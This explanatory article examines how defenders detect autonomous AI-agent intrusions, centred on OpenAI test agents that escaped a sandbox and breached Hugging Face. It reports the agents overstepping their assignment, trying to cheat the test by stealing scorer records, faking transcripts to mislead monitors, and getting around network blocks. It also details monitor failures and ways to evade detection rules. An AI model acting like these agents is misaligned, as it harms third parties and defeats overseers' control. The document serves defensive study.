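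Intruders have many valid credentials to choose from. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025, and found that about 64% of the valid secrets it had discovered in 2022 still worked four years later, according to Help Net Security.

An identity that belongs to a supplier is even harder to judge, because customers expect it to access their systems. In October 2026 Microsoft attributed an ARTEX campaign to a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group had compromised application identities connected to ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a backup service, and used them to attempt sign-ins to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft environments. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* notes that this figure counts attempts, not confirmed breaches. It also explains that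 cutting off the supplier was not enough, because in some environments the intruders had added credentials or changed permissions, which remain after the supplier's connection ends. ConnectWise could disable its connections, but it couldn't check every customer's environment for these changes.

Monitoring can miss even an unsubtle theft if the request is valid. In November 2026 WorkOS, a developer tools company, confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its test environment and breached an internal sales application. The application was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for developers' own machines. Nothing limited how much data a caller could extract, and the company's monitoring did not flag the extraction.

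### Activity spread over identities and addresses

The intruder in the Sysdig case used 19 identities, made up of five user accounts and 14 temporary sessions under six roles. They also used a tool that changed the source address with each request. Sysdig published 18 addresses from the attack and marked 14 of them as VPN addresses.

Many rules count events per identity or per address, so an intruder can evade them by spreading the activity across many identities or addresses. Suppose a rule fires when one identity makes more than 100 requests to list resources within ten minutes. An intruder who makes 1,000 such requests in that time as one user triggers it. If the intruder splits the requests evenly over 19 identities, each makes about 53 and the rule doesn't fire.

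The analyst has to link the identities back together within the same limited time. The audit log records which identity took on each role and which one created each new key, but following these links takes time, and the intruder lengthened the chain by sometimes taking on a role only to reach another.

Blocking addresses one at a time does little against an intruder who keeps changing them. The changes can still be detected, because it is unusual for one temporary credential to be used from many places, and Elastic has a rule for detecting this. Microsoft and GitGuardian suggest looking for one source that signs in as several service identities, or one application that requests access to several Azure services in a short period. Changing addresses can help an intruder avoid the first check, but the second is harder to avoid this way.

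### Volume and short-lived machines

The time budget holds only if a person or program looks at the alert as soon as it arrives, and an intruder who triggers many alerts can prevent that. If an analyst spends 30 minutes on each alert and the important one is tenth in line, it waits four and a half hours before anyone opens it.

Agents can produce many records. According to @IT, Google saw an ARTEX agent generate 27 AWS events in 23 seconds while checking its permissions. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports that Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed sign-ins in Storm-0940's campaign, peaking at 2,900 a minute. The agent that broke into Hugging Face spread its thousands of actions across many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code).

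Each short-lived environment looks like a new machine with new processes and files, which gives an analyst more things to connect. It may also disappear before anyone can examine it. The rented machine in the Sysdig case ran for five minutes, about as long as AWS takes to deliver the record that it started. A responder who reacted to that record immediately would have found the machine in the audit log, but its memory would already have been lost.

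Small traces of an attack can disappear in under a second. In one intrusion, an ARTEX agent tested whether it could write to an Azure storage area by creating and deleting something there, all within about 330 to 400 milliseconds. A tool that periodically lists the contents of storage would find nothing. The test would appear only in a log of each operation, if the customer had turned that log on.

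### Ordinary destinations and missing logs

Network monitoring often looks for contact with known malicious servers. At Hugging Face, the agent passed its instructions and data through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and datasets stored on Hugging Face itself, and kept moving between them. A list of bad addresses goes out of date quickly against such an intruder, and many companies can't block these services because their own staff use them.

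In the Sysdig case, the intruder received the new administrator keys in the altered function's normal reply and later stored scripts in the victim's own buckets. Neither step required the victim's systems to contact a suspicious server.

Logs that the customer never turned on cause a more lasting problem, because no later investigation can recover them. Before using the victim's AI models, the intruder checked whether the account logged the content of model requests and found that it did not. They then made 13 calls to models from several companies, including Claude, DeepSeek and Llama. The audit log still listed the calls, but the customer had no record of what the intruder asked or received.

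The check was visible because it was a request to AWS like any other. Sysdig had seen the same check in earlier LLMjacking attacks, so it could serve as a warning in accounts where administrators rarely look at that setting. The intruder also read the victim's audit log events and the findings of an AWS tool that reports excessive permissions, and such records can show an intruder where the gaps in a defense are.

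### When legitimate agents are fast too

Microsoft considers bursts of activity at machine speed the most reliable sign of ARTEX. This sign works best in a company where nothing else behaves that way. But many companies now run their own coding agents and automated data pipelines, which also send dozens of requests in a few seconds and retry the ones that fail.

If a company's own agents produce 50 such bursts a day and a real attack happens once a year, a rule that fires on every burst will raise about 18,250 false alarms for each real attack. At three minutes per alarm, even a perfectly accurate investigator would spend more than 900 hours a year on triage, almost all of it dismissing false alarms.

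If defenders exempt approved tools from monitoring, an intruder can hide inside them. Elastic advises against trusting a whole tool or everything it starts. In attacks on cryptocurrency companies, a suspected North Korean group changed the settings of Claude Code so that opening it would download a backdoor. The group also created access tokens and named them after Microsoft's Copilot to blend in. The intruder in the Sysdig case labeled one session "claude-session", but Brucato and Clark don't call this a disguise. They list it among names that seem to reflect the intruder's purpose.

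### Does the noise help?

One could reasonably object that if AI agents fail so often and leave so many traces, they should be easier to catch than a careful human. Google's researchers say that current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traffic and code that help defenders. ARTEX doesn't hide its commands by default. Google also found cases where protective software on individual machines stopped the agents from spreading, and one where several agents seem to have overwritten each other's work.

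An attacker's noisy activity helps defenders most when it reaches systems that legitimate users don't visit. For about a month from October 3, 2026, ARTEX agents looking for access to AI models sent requests to decoy servers that Amazon had built to look like model services. The requests contained the agents' working notes, which revealed their targets to Amazon, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. A careful human attacker would have been less likely to send those notes to an unknown server.

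Noisy activity helps defenders prevent damage only if it appears early enough for them to act. In the Sysdig case, the failed role requests came two minutes before the intruder gained administrator access, too late to prevent that step. In an attack that lasts hours, the same failures could give defenders time to stop it. Wisniewski, the Sophos executive who called such attacks "noisy, but fast", told TechTarget that round-the-clock monitoring is not enough without a round-the-clock ability to react. *Forty-four hours* (Kjoelen, 2026), from the security company Barracuda, describes a 44-hour "machine-speed" intrusion. It began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts before anyone detected it, according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. Defenders would have had ample time to respond, which suggests that detection failed before the speed of triage could matter.

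Failed attempts can hide the one that worked, because each failure leaves an error while a successful sign-in with a stolen credential leaves a normal record. An analyst who sees thousands of failures may conclude that the defenses held. A better response is to search for actions by the same identity or source that succeeded. In the Sysdig case, this search would have found three successful role changes in the same minute as the refusals.

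An attack can also be easier for a cloud provider to notice than for any one customer. If Storm-0940's 151,000 failed sign-ins were spread evenly over the 2,250 customers it targeted, each customer saw about 67. Microsoft could see the full volume, but a single customer might have blamed its share on a misconfigured program.

The evidence that agents are noisy is also biased, because it comes from attacks that someone noticed. Google's *The evolving role of the red team* argues that highly targeted attackers hesitate to use agents because a mistake could lose them hard-won access, while ransomware groups accept some clumsiness in return for speed and volume. If so, the attacks that defenders know about come disproportionately from people who don't mind being detected. One campaign already looks more careful. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarizes a report by the security company CrowdStrike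 on a China-linked group that targeted more than 200 organizations in 11 days. Directed by a human operator, the group's agents deliberately avoided machines that ran protective monitoring software.

Google expects autonomous attacks to become harder to detect. On October 30, 2026, its researchers forecast that noisy attacks with little or no human involvement would begin within one to three months, and stealthier, fully autonomous ones within three to six. Google reported an example of the first kind 17 days later. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that compared software before and after a security update to find the flaw, then launched an attack, with no person involved. If the second forecast is also right, detection rules that depend on an agent's failures could start to miss attacks between late January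 and late April 2027.

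## What happened at Hugging Face, and who noticed what?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented autonomous attack so far. Hugging Face has published an account, as have the company whose agents carried out the attack and an outside evaluator. Together, the accounts show which warning signs reached people and what those people did.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent is given a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block such work in its public products to see the most the models could do. The agents were not meant to have access to the internet, but they reached it through a server that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages.

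### The size of the attack

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions by the agents, according to its replay page, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. They run from 02:28 on July 9 to 14:14 on July 13 (all times here are UTC). Daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, put 4,914 of them, or 28%, on July 9 and 10. The agents spent those two days mostly on a test environment that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open, which they took over and used as a base. They did not get anything out of Hugging Face's production systems until July 11.

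Hugging Face could not have monitored that base. It retrieved the agents' logs from there while stopping the attack and later matched them with its own records. The figure of 17,600 actions therefore counts what the agents did, and Hugging Face could have seen only some of those actions through its own monitoring.

The number of agents became public later still, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that about 1,200 agents were communicating through an improvised message board on the package server, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release,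 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the main steps. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face and posted them to the board. At 04:38 on July 11 a dataset that an agent uploaded made one of Hugging Face's processing machines return its own secrets. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on such a machine. According to noze, an old configuration mistake let the agents use one stolen credential to gain administrator rights in several clusters at 22:43. OpenAI puts that step around midnight.

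The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the machines, called workers, that process datasets. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they read was in five datasets. Quotations of Hugging Face's timeline differ on what these datasets held. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reproduces passages that describe them as holding solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a more careful version, in which the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the two tests.

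At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks some outside process probably killed them. The attack had shrunk a day and a half before the last recorded action, and Hugging Face's defenses were not the cause. When the company locked out the remaining agents, one of them attributed the errors to an overloaded service and decided to wait.

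### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face inferred from the traces that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, and OpenAI describes their aim similarly. METR, whose investigators could read the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), gives a slightly different account.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would review their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of other test runs, which could show how the scorer worked. One agent that directed many others also hoped that Hugging Face's machines were serving the test programs, so that the group could swap in easier ones. OpenAI had never turned on the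 transcript check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the calculated flags, without breaking into Hugging Face.

METR's version fits the stolen files better. *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored SC Media article by a security firm that found two of the agents' public storage areas, describes five files copied from Hugging Face. The files came from an earlier agent's attempt at a security test and included the checker's feedback, the agent's strategy notes and a transcript of its session.

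The test pushed the agents towards cheating. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's own trials, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents that joined the attack recognized that it was outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

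A defender looking at the tools would not have seen any of this. The security firm found tools for listing everything in a cloud account, reading old disk copies and trying to enter a database, and judged that they could equally have belonged to an intruder with much broader aims. The one sign of restraint was that every destructive request the agent made to the cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without performing it, according to a Hugging Face engineer quoted by Fortune.

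### Eight weeks of signals

OpenAI's report and Hugging Face's disclosure together give the following record. Several of the dates fall on weekends.

| Date (2026) | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around Tuesday, May 26 | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| Saturday, June 27 | A monitoring tool reported a port sweep (a search for open network connections) in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
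| Sunday, July 5 | The package server had failed under the agents' activity. Responders found an unauthorized permanent user and added software | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13, Saturday to Monday | Several Hugging Face security tools produced signals, and AI triage eventually linked them | Hugging Face revoked credentials, cut the agents off and rebuilt machines |
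| Thursday, July 16 | Hugging Face announced an attack by an AI agent | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| Sunday, July 19 | A monitoring tool reported unusual identity requests connected with OpenAI's package server | OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
| Monday, July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service | The companies compared notes, and OpenAI blocked the test completely |

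*OpenAI dates its inquiry as a customer to July 17, and Willison dates it to July 16.*

Fifty-five days passed between the May sighting and the discovery that OpenAI's agents were the intruders. The port sweep came two weeks before the first secret was taken from Hugging Face.

### Where the chain broke at OpenAI

At OpenAI the signals got stuck at different places on the seven-step path from an attacker's action to a response.

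The May sighting seems to have stopped at the fifth step, where an alert moves up to whoever must respond. People had noticed the behavior, so no rule was needed. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or understand why agents talking to each other mattered.

The June 27 alert fired after a tool recorded the sweep and a rule matched it. Responders investigated and correctly concluded that agents in a cyber test were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems, but they let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. One likely explanation is that the activity seemed innocent because these agents were supposed to be attacking something. The agents had obtained administrator access to the package server the evening before the alert.

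Hugging Face knew it had an intruder but had to work out that the intruder was an AI agent. OpenAI knew from June 27 that AI agents were behind the strange activity, which may have made it harder to recognize the activity as an intrusion. A company that runs its own agents can close an investigation too early because it has traced the activity to one of them.

OpenAI acted quickly on July 5. It treated the event as the compromise of one server and closed the holes it found, but it did not correlate the event with the earlier signals. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on July 6, and at 00:06 on July 8 the agents were on the internet again by a different route. Some of them ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use. Stopping only the June run would probably not have prevented the attack either, because later runs found the same opportunities. To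 prevent it, OpenAI would have had to suspend this kind of test until it understood what the agents were doing.

OpenAI reports no alerts between July 8 and July 19, a period that covers the whole attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether the records were missing or the alert rules were. On July 9 OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. A refusal like that is a record that an alert rule could have matched. An OpenAI manager who took the quiet after the July 5 repairs as evidence that they had worked would have been wrong, and only testing the repaired system could have shown it.

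The July 16 disclosure gave OpenAI another chance to connect the attack to its own tests. OpenAI had known for eleven days that agents in its cyber tests had taken over a server, and now another company was describing an attack by an agent apparently built on a security-research framework. OpenAI asked about its own data. But the disclosure contained no network addresses or server names that OpenAI could have searched for in its logs, and many other people were running agents that could attack.

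The alert on July 19, at 12:03, concerned a different attack. Agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, had found keys that earlier agents left behind and were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 14:43 agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. This alert reached people who acted on it, but they did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37, two hours and 54 minutes after agents read the secrets. By then the Hugging Face intrusion had been over for six days. OpenAI did not detect that intrusion as it happened, and discovered it while investigating this one.

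### Where the chain broke at Hugging Face

The attack unfolded over many hours, so speed was not Hugging Face's main difficulty. Eleven and a half hours passed between the first leaked secrets and the first command on one of its machines, and more than six hours passed between that command and the attacker gaining administrator rights in several clusters. An analyst who needed 40 minutes from action to verdict would have had time to intervene before either later step, if an alert had prompted them to look.

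Hugging Face's published accounts seem to disagree about why this did not happen. Its July 16 disclosure said that correlating signals had exposed the compromise. Eleven days later, it published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to noze's summary of the timeline, several layers of security tools had produced signals, but the alerts were not rated severe enough and nobody combined the signals into one picture while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked but came late. In that case, noze's "while the attack was running" is slightly too strong, because agents were still active when Hugging Face revoked their credentials.

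In its disclosure, published on a Thursday, the company said it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday, July 13, it detected the intrusion at least 43 hours after the first secrets leaked.

Good evidence, including noze's summary, supports the conclusion that alerts were ranked too low. The summary does not mention the weekend, but it is reasonable to infer that the weekend made things worse, because July 11 and 12 were a Saturday and a Sunday and Hugging Face's repairs included paging on any day of the week. It is plausible that a serious alert sat unread from Saturday until Monday, but that is a guess.

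In terms of the seven steps, recording and matching worked at least partly, correlation came late, and low severity kept the alerts from being escalated. Matching missed some of the evidence in the logs because the agents disguised much of what they sent, and ordinary rules could not decode it. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Hugging Face found the rest once it had worked out their encoding.

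The agents stored tools and stolen data in public Hugging Face repositories. The security firm that wrote about two of those repositories collected 510 files uploaded over eight and a half hours on July 11 and 12, including an AWS session credential that was still valid when an agent posted it. Anyone watching the repositories could have followed part of the attack live. The firm sells threat monitoring, so it has an interest in saying so, but other researchers can check the files because Hugging Face had sent them to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Such a scan would probably not have raised the alarm, because scanners are best at recognizing known software and the agents had written these tools themselves.

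Hugging Face also had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. According to METR, Hugging Face rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic on July 10 because they came from an OpenAI server. When OpenAI contacted it on July 20, Hugging Face reported that its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found. The published accounts do not establish when Hugging Face noticed the server's name or whether it recognized the name as OpenAI's. Its July 16 disclosure had considered that the attacker's model might be a public model tricked into misbehaving or an open-weight model without restrictions, but not that the attack might be an AI company's own test.

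### Would OpenAI's other monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI argues that safeguards it uses elsewhere would have detected the incident. Its boldest claim is that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In this monitoring, an automated system checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI had mainly monitored staff use of its coding agents this way and has since extended the monitoring to research tests.

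The timing is believable. Agents were writing on the new message board by 16:01 on July 8, sixty hours before Hugging Face's first secrets leaked, and they reasoned openly. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR also found that agents that put a lot of effort into faking other parts of their transcripts seemed to make little effort to disguise their reasoning.

The claim is weaker as evidence about detection in general, because OpenAI expanded and revised the monitoring after studying this incident and is describing how it would do on a case its designers already knew. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because the same report describes cheating as common in training and tests, mostly in mild forms such as finding an answer on a public website. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI ran 20,000 test agents a week and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 200,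 responders would get 100 false alarms a week. At half an hour each, those would take 50 hours.

Paging responders also doesn't guarantee that they will intervene. The port-sweep alert reached them on June 27, and they decided to let the test continue. A rule that OpenAI introduced afterwards may be the more important change. Paged teams are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The June 27 alert was genuine, so the test would have had to stop under that rule.

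OpenAI and METR disagree on whether the logs available to monitors were reliable. OpenAI says it observed no case in which the agents' attempts to falsify their tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent made it look as though it had run one command while running another. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. OpenAI and METR may be referring to different logs. If they mean the same ones, a monitor that checked only commands and results could have missed an agent that used this method for more than a test, and the agents' unguarded reasoning would have been better evidence.

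OpenAI also says that a model that reviews risky actions in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it was tried on, but OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't say how many runs it used. It says the filters on its public products would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. METR, which did not study the question, thinks it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. But the assignment was to attack software, so the filters would have flagged the assigned work too, which is why OpenAI had turned them off. The filters can stop a public user from starting such an attack, but they are little help in telling an authorized test from one that has escaped.

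Hugging Face could not have used any of these methods because it had no access to the agents' reasoning. Only whoever runs an agent can monitor its chain of thought, so the victim has to rely on its own records.

### Whose failure was it?

Security engineers have questioned whether we can learn much about AI from the incident. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls it a major operational failure. OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but gave all of them access to one shared server that could reach the network. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that someone will eventually break out, so they add further barriers and monitoring. Horatau thinks OpenAI did not plan for a breakout.

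OpenAI's detection record mostly supports Horatau. Staff had seen the message board in May and again in June, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. His argument explains less about Hugging Face, which was not running hostile code as an experiment. Hugging Face says the agents used familiar weaknesses that a capable person could have found. It says the volume was different, because its defenders had to connect thousands of faint signals from several systems while the agents kept trying new paths. OpenAI goes further and calls the incident a critical shift in the security landscape. That claim has some basis, since the agents did find previously unknown flaws and share them with each other, but OpenAI also has to explain why its safeguards failed, and it benefits from describing the attacker as unprecedented.

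Bruce Schneier, a security expert, asked on his blog why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. He compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A reader replied that prosecutors in the Morris case had proved intent, and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law was not written for.

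### What outsiders could check

OpenAI at first disclosed little. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident on July 23, and by July 24 AI executives were publicly demanding more detail. OpenAI promised and later published a technical report, and it invited METR and Redwood to investigate the agents' behavior.

METR and Redwood's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could study, June 26 to July 13, which left out the May sightings and the July 19 break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It also supplied the data and could remove any information that was not public. METR says it knows of no important removals beyond those it marks in the text. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the research model that did most of the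 attacking because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and expects that others remain. It also found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that a deceptive code submission to Hugging Face was malicious. METR noticed no instance of the model misleading it on purpose, but could not rule it out.

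These limits affect some findings more than others. The findings on the number of agents and the existence of the board rest on a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR estimates that its transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The claim that the agents cared more about the scorer than about the answers is less secure, because METR's account of why they acted depends more on selected passages and on summaries by the analysis agents.

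METR's independence also matters. It took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledges that some drafting and editing decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. However, after METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it a much fuller set of transcripts.

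The most important limit for a defender is that METR and Redwood agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their task. The security company CrowdStrike validated key findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser. The dates of OpenAI's alerts and its account of how its staff interpreted them therefore rest mainly on OpenAI's word. Hugging Face's account of the signals it missed also rests mainly on its own word, though others can compare it with the logs Hugging Face recovered from the agents' base.

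## Which traces reveal an attack, and which reveal an AI agent?

Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the July attack, but the alerts were rated too low in severity for anyone to act in time. To do better, a defender has to decide which traces need an immediate response.

An outcome signal is evidence of a harmful result, such as a program reading a secret it has no use for, regardless of who or what caused it. These signals help a defender know that an intrusion is under way. An agent signal is evidence that an AI agent, rather than a person or a fixed script, chose the actions. It helps a defender know that an AI is behind an intrusion, but it doesn't establish that anything is wrong, since many companies run their own agents.

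### Four outcomes that intruders can hardly avoid

Elastic matched each stage of the Hugging Face attack to detection rules it sells, and identified four outcomes that recur in this attack and similar ones.

One sign of an attack is a service that starts an unexpected program. A web application or a dataset worker runs the same few programs every day, so if it suddenly opens a command shell or a download tool, someone has probably tricked it into running their code. The new program runs under the service's own account, which looks normal, so the useful clue is which program started it. A customer needs process monitoring on the machine to see this. Even that would probably have missed the first leak at Hugging Face. According to the company's timeline, which Schneier on Security quotes, the agents made the dataset loader return the contents of local files, which a loader can do without starting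 another program.

Intruders also collect secrets. On a machine, they read environment variables (settings a program receives at startup, often including passwords), open the files where cloud tools keep credentials, or search many files for words such as "key". A legitimate program usually reads only the secrets it needs, so a broad search is a warning sign. In a container cluster, the same sign can appear in the audit log as one identity reading many secrets within a short time.

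The third outcome is the use of a stolen credential from a new place or for a new purpose. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intrusion from May 2026 that began in marimo, a notebook program for data work. The intruder took AWS credentials from the machine and used them to make 12 requests in 22 seconds from 11 addresses, repeatedly asking for a stored secret. A rule that counts requests per address would miss this, but a rule that looks for one credential used from many addresses would probably catch it.

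The last outcome is contact with an unusual destination, often just after a program has encoded some data. Because the destination may be an ordinary public website, a rule has to compare each machine's traffic with its past traffic. A dataset worker has no obvious reason to visit a text-sharing site, though an office laptop might. The comparison works less well for traffic to datasets on Hugging Face, where the agents also left data, because the company's workers presumably contact those all day.

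These signals work whether the intruder is a person, a script or an agent, because an intruder can change how a step is done more easily than skip it. Clark contrasts them with the patterns left by prepared attack tools, which tend to send every victim the same commands in the same order, even with the same typo. Defenders have long written rules to detect those patterns, but an agent writes new commands for each target, so the rules soon stop working against it.

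Security practitioners disagree about whether one signal is enough. Elastic argues that attackers can evade detection based on a sequence of events more easily than detection based on a single durable outcome. TechRadar's *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, an opinion piece by a director at the data company Cribl, argues that individual techniques are weak signals and that the order and speed of events are more informative. It cites a study by Anthropic of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The least capable actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most capable about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor measure of how dangerous an attacker is.

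That study ranks attackers, though, and doesn't measure how often a technique appears in innocent work. A web server opening a command shell is rare enough to deserve an alert by itself. Administrators list accounts every day, so a rule that detects account listing is useless unless it also considers the surrounding events. Those sequences are harder to piece together when an intruder spreads the steps across many identities, as in the AWS attack of November 2025, which used 19.

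### What made responders suspect an agent

When responders conclude that AI was involved in an attack, they may mean that a model wrote the code or that a model chose what to do next. A model can write the code for an attack that a person directs throughout.

Most of the evidence of AI use in the November 2025 attack is in the text and code the intruder produced. Brucato and Clark report that the intruder tried to enter several AWS accounts, including three outside the victim's organization. One had the ID 123456789012, another had the digits in descending order, and the third may belong to a real company. A script that the intruder stored in the victim's account tried to download training code from a nonexistent repository under Anthropic's name. The intruder also labeled sessions with words such as "explore", "pwned" and "escalation", and very quickly produced well-commented code with thorough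 error handling. A person working with a chat assistant could have left all these traces, which fits Sysdig's description of the attack as AI-assisted.

Explanatory comments in code have the same limitation. In the JADEPUFFER extortion case, comments explained the purpose of each step and ranked databases by expected return. Clark notes that models, unlike people, annotate single-use commands by default. But Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) reports on a suspected ransomware operator who personally directed Claude Code, asking it, for example, which of a victim's databases mattered most. AI-assisted activity in those intrusions also left descriptions of reconnaissance and telltale labels on victims' systems.

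The 31-second recovery from a failed login in the JADEPUFFER case is better evidence that a model was choosing what to do next. Twelve seconds after the failure, the agent was testing both a default password and a possible fault in how it had stored its own. Nineteen seconds later, it sent 15 lines of code that replaced the faulty method. Later, a command to delete a database failed because other data depended on it, and the next attempt switched off the check that had blocked the deletion. A script can retry or fall back on alternatives, but its author has to foresee each fault. A quick person pasting errors into a chat assistant might manage one such repair in 31 seconds, but would be unlikely to keep that up through an attack that used more than 600 separate pieces of code.

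Clark also counts the ransom note's payment address as evidence, although its origin is unclear. His remaining evidence is stronger. In sessions weeks apart, the intruder read text that someone had planted on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. That rules out a simple script but not a human intruder.

Timing can also show that a person and a model shared the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* describes an attack in September 2026 that the security company Bitdefender investigated. The intruder ran a command, repeated it unchanged after 41 seconds, changed one part after another 49 seconds, and 47 seconds later rewrote it completely for a different tool. People usually need longer for a rewrite than for a small edit. The next nine retries came 40 to 101 seconds apart regardless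 of the size of the change, while moving to a new task took minutes. Bitdefender infers that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries. A person copying errors into a chat assistant would produce similar gaps, so the evidence that a model was involved is stronger than the evidence that it could act without a person relaying messages.

The marimo case has the most detailed argument for a model in control. Clark asks whether someone wrote the commands before the session or something composed them as it went along, and points to four features:

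- The intruder copied tables from a database that nothing on the machine identified, including one called "credential". Clark thinks it guessed the name from the kind of application it expected.
- A planning note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among the commands.
- The commands suited a program that would read the results. They put separators between outputs, capped the number of lines and discarded error messages.
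- The intruder took values such as a database password from one result and used them in the next step.

The guessed table name is weaker evidence than Clark suggests, because the intruder had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and may have read the name there. Clark concedes that any one of the command habits could appear in a careful person's script. His argument depends on all of them appearing together within 113 seconds, in sessions from six addresses, against a target the intruder didn't know.

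Elastic lists mistakes that responders noticed at Hugging Face: the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled moves with malformed or pointless commands, and left encryption keys behind. Their searches also included names from the security test, which revealed their objective. However, repetition doesn't necessarily mean that an agent lost track of its work. Redwood Research and METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and two agents trying the same thing look much like one that forgets. Hugging Face could also study the agents' own logs, while a victim with only its own records would see fewer of these mistakes.

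### Could someone else have left the trace?

An intruder might want to pass for an AI agent. After the Hugging Face case, a criminal could make an attack look like an escaped AI test, hoping the victim would spend its first hours calling AI companies. None of the published cases establishes that an intruder did this, but most of the traces would be easy to fake.

| Trace | A person | A fixed script | A forger | As models improve |
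|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating actions that succeeded | Yes, especially in a team | Yes, if it retries blindly | Easy | Fades as agents keep better notes |
| Skilled moves, then pointless ones | Yes, with borrowed tools | Yes, if part of it breaks | Easy | Fades |
| Invented accounts or repositories | Yes, from copied examples | Yes, if a model wrote it | Easy | Fades |
| Code that narrates itself | Rarely by hand, easily with a chat assistant | Yes, if a model wrote it | Easy | Ends when the operator forbids comments |
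| Goals visible in searches | Yes | Yes | Easy, and useful for misleading | Ends when the operator forbids it |
| Commands shaped for a program to read | Sometimes | Yes | Easy | Probably lasts |
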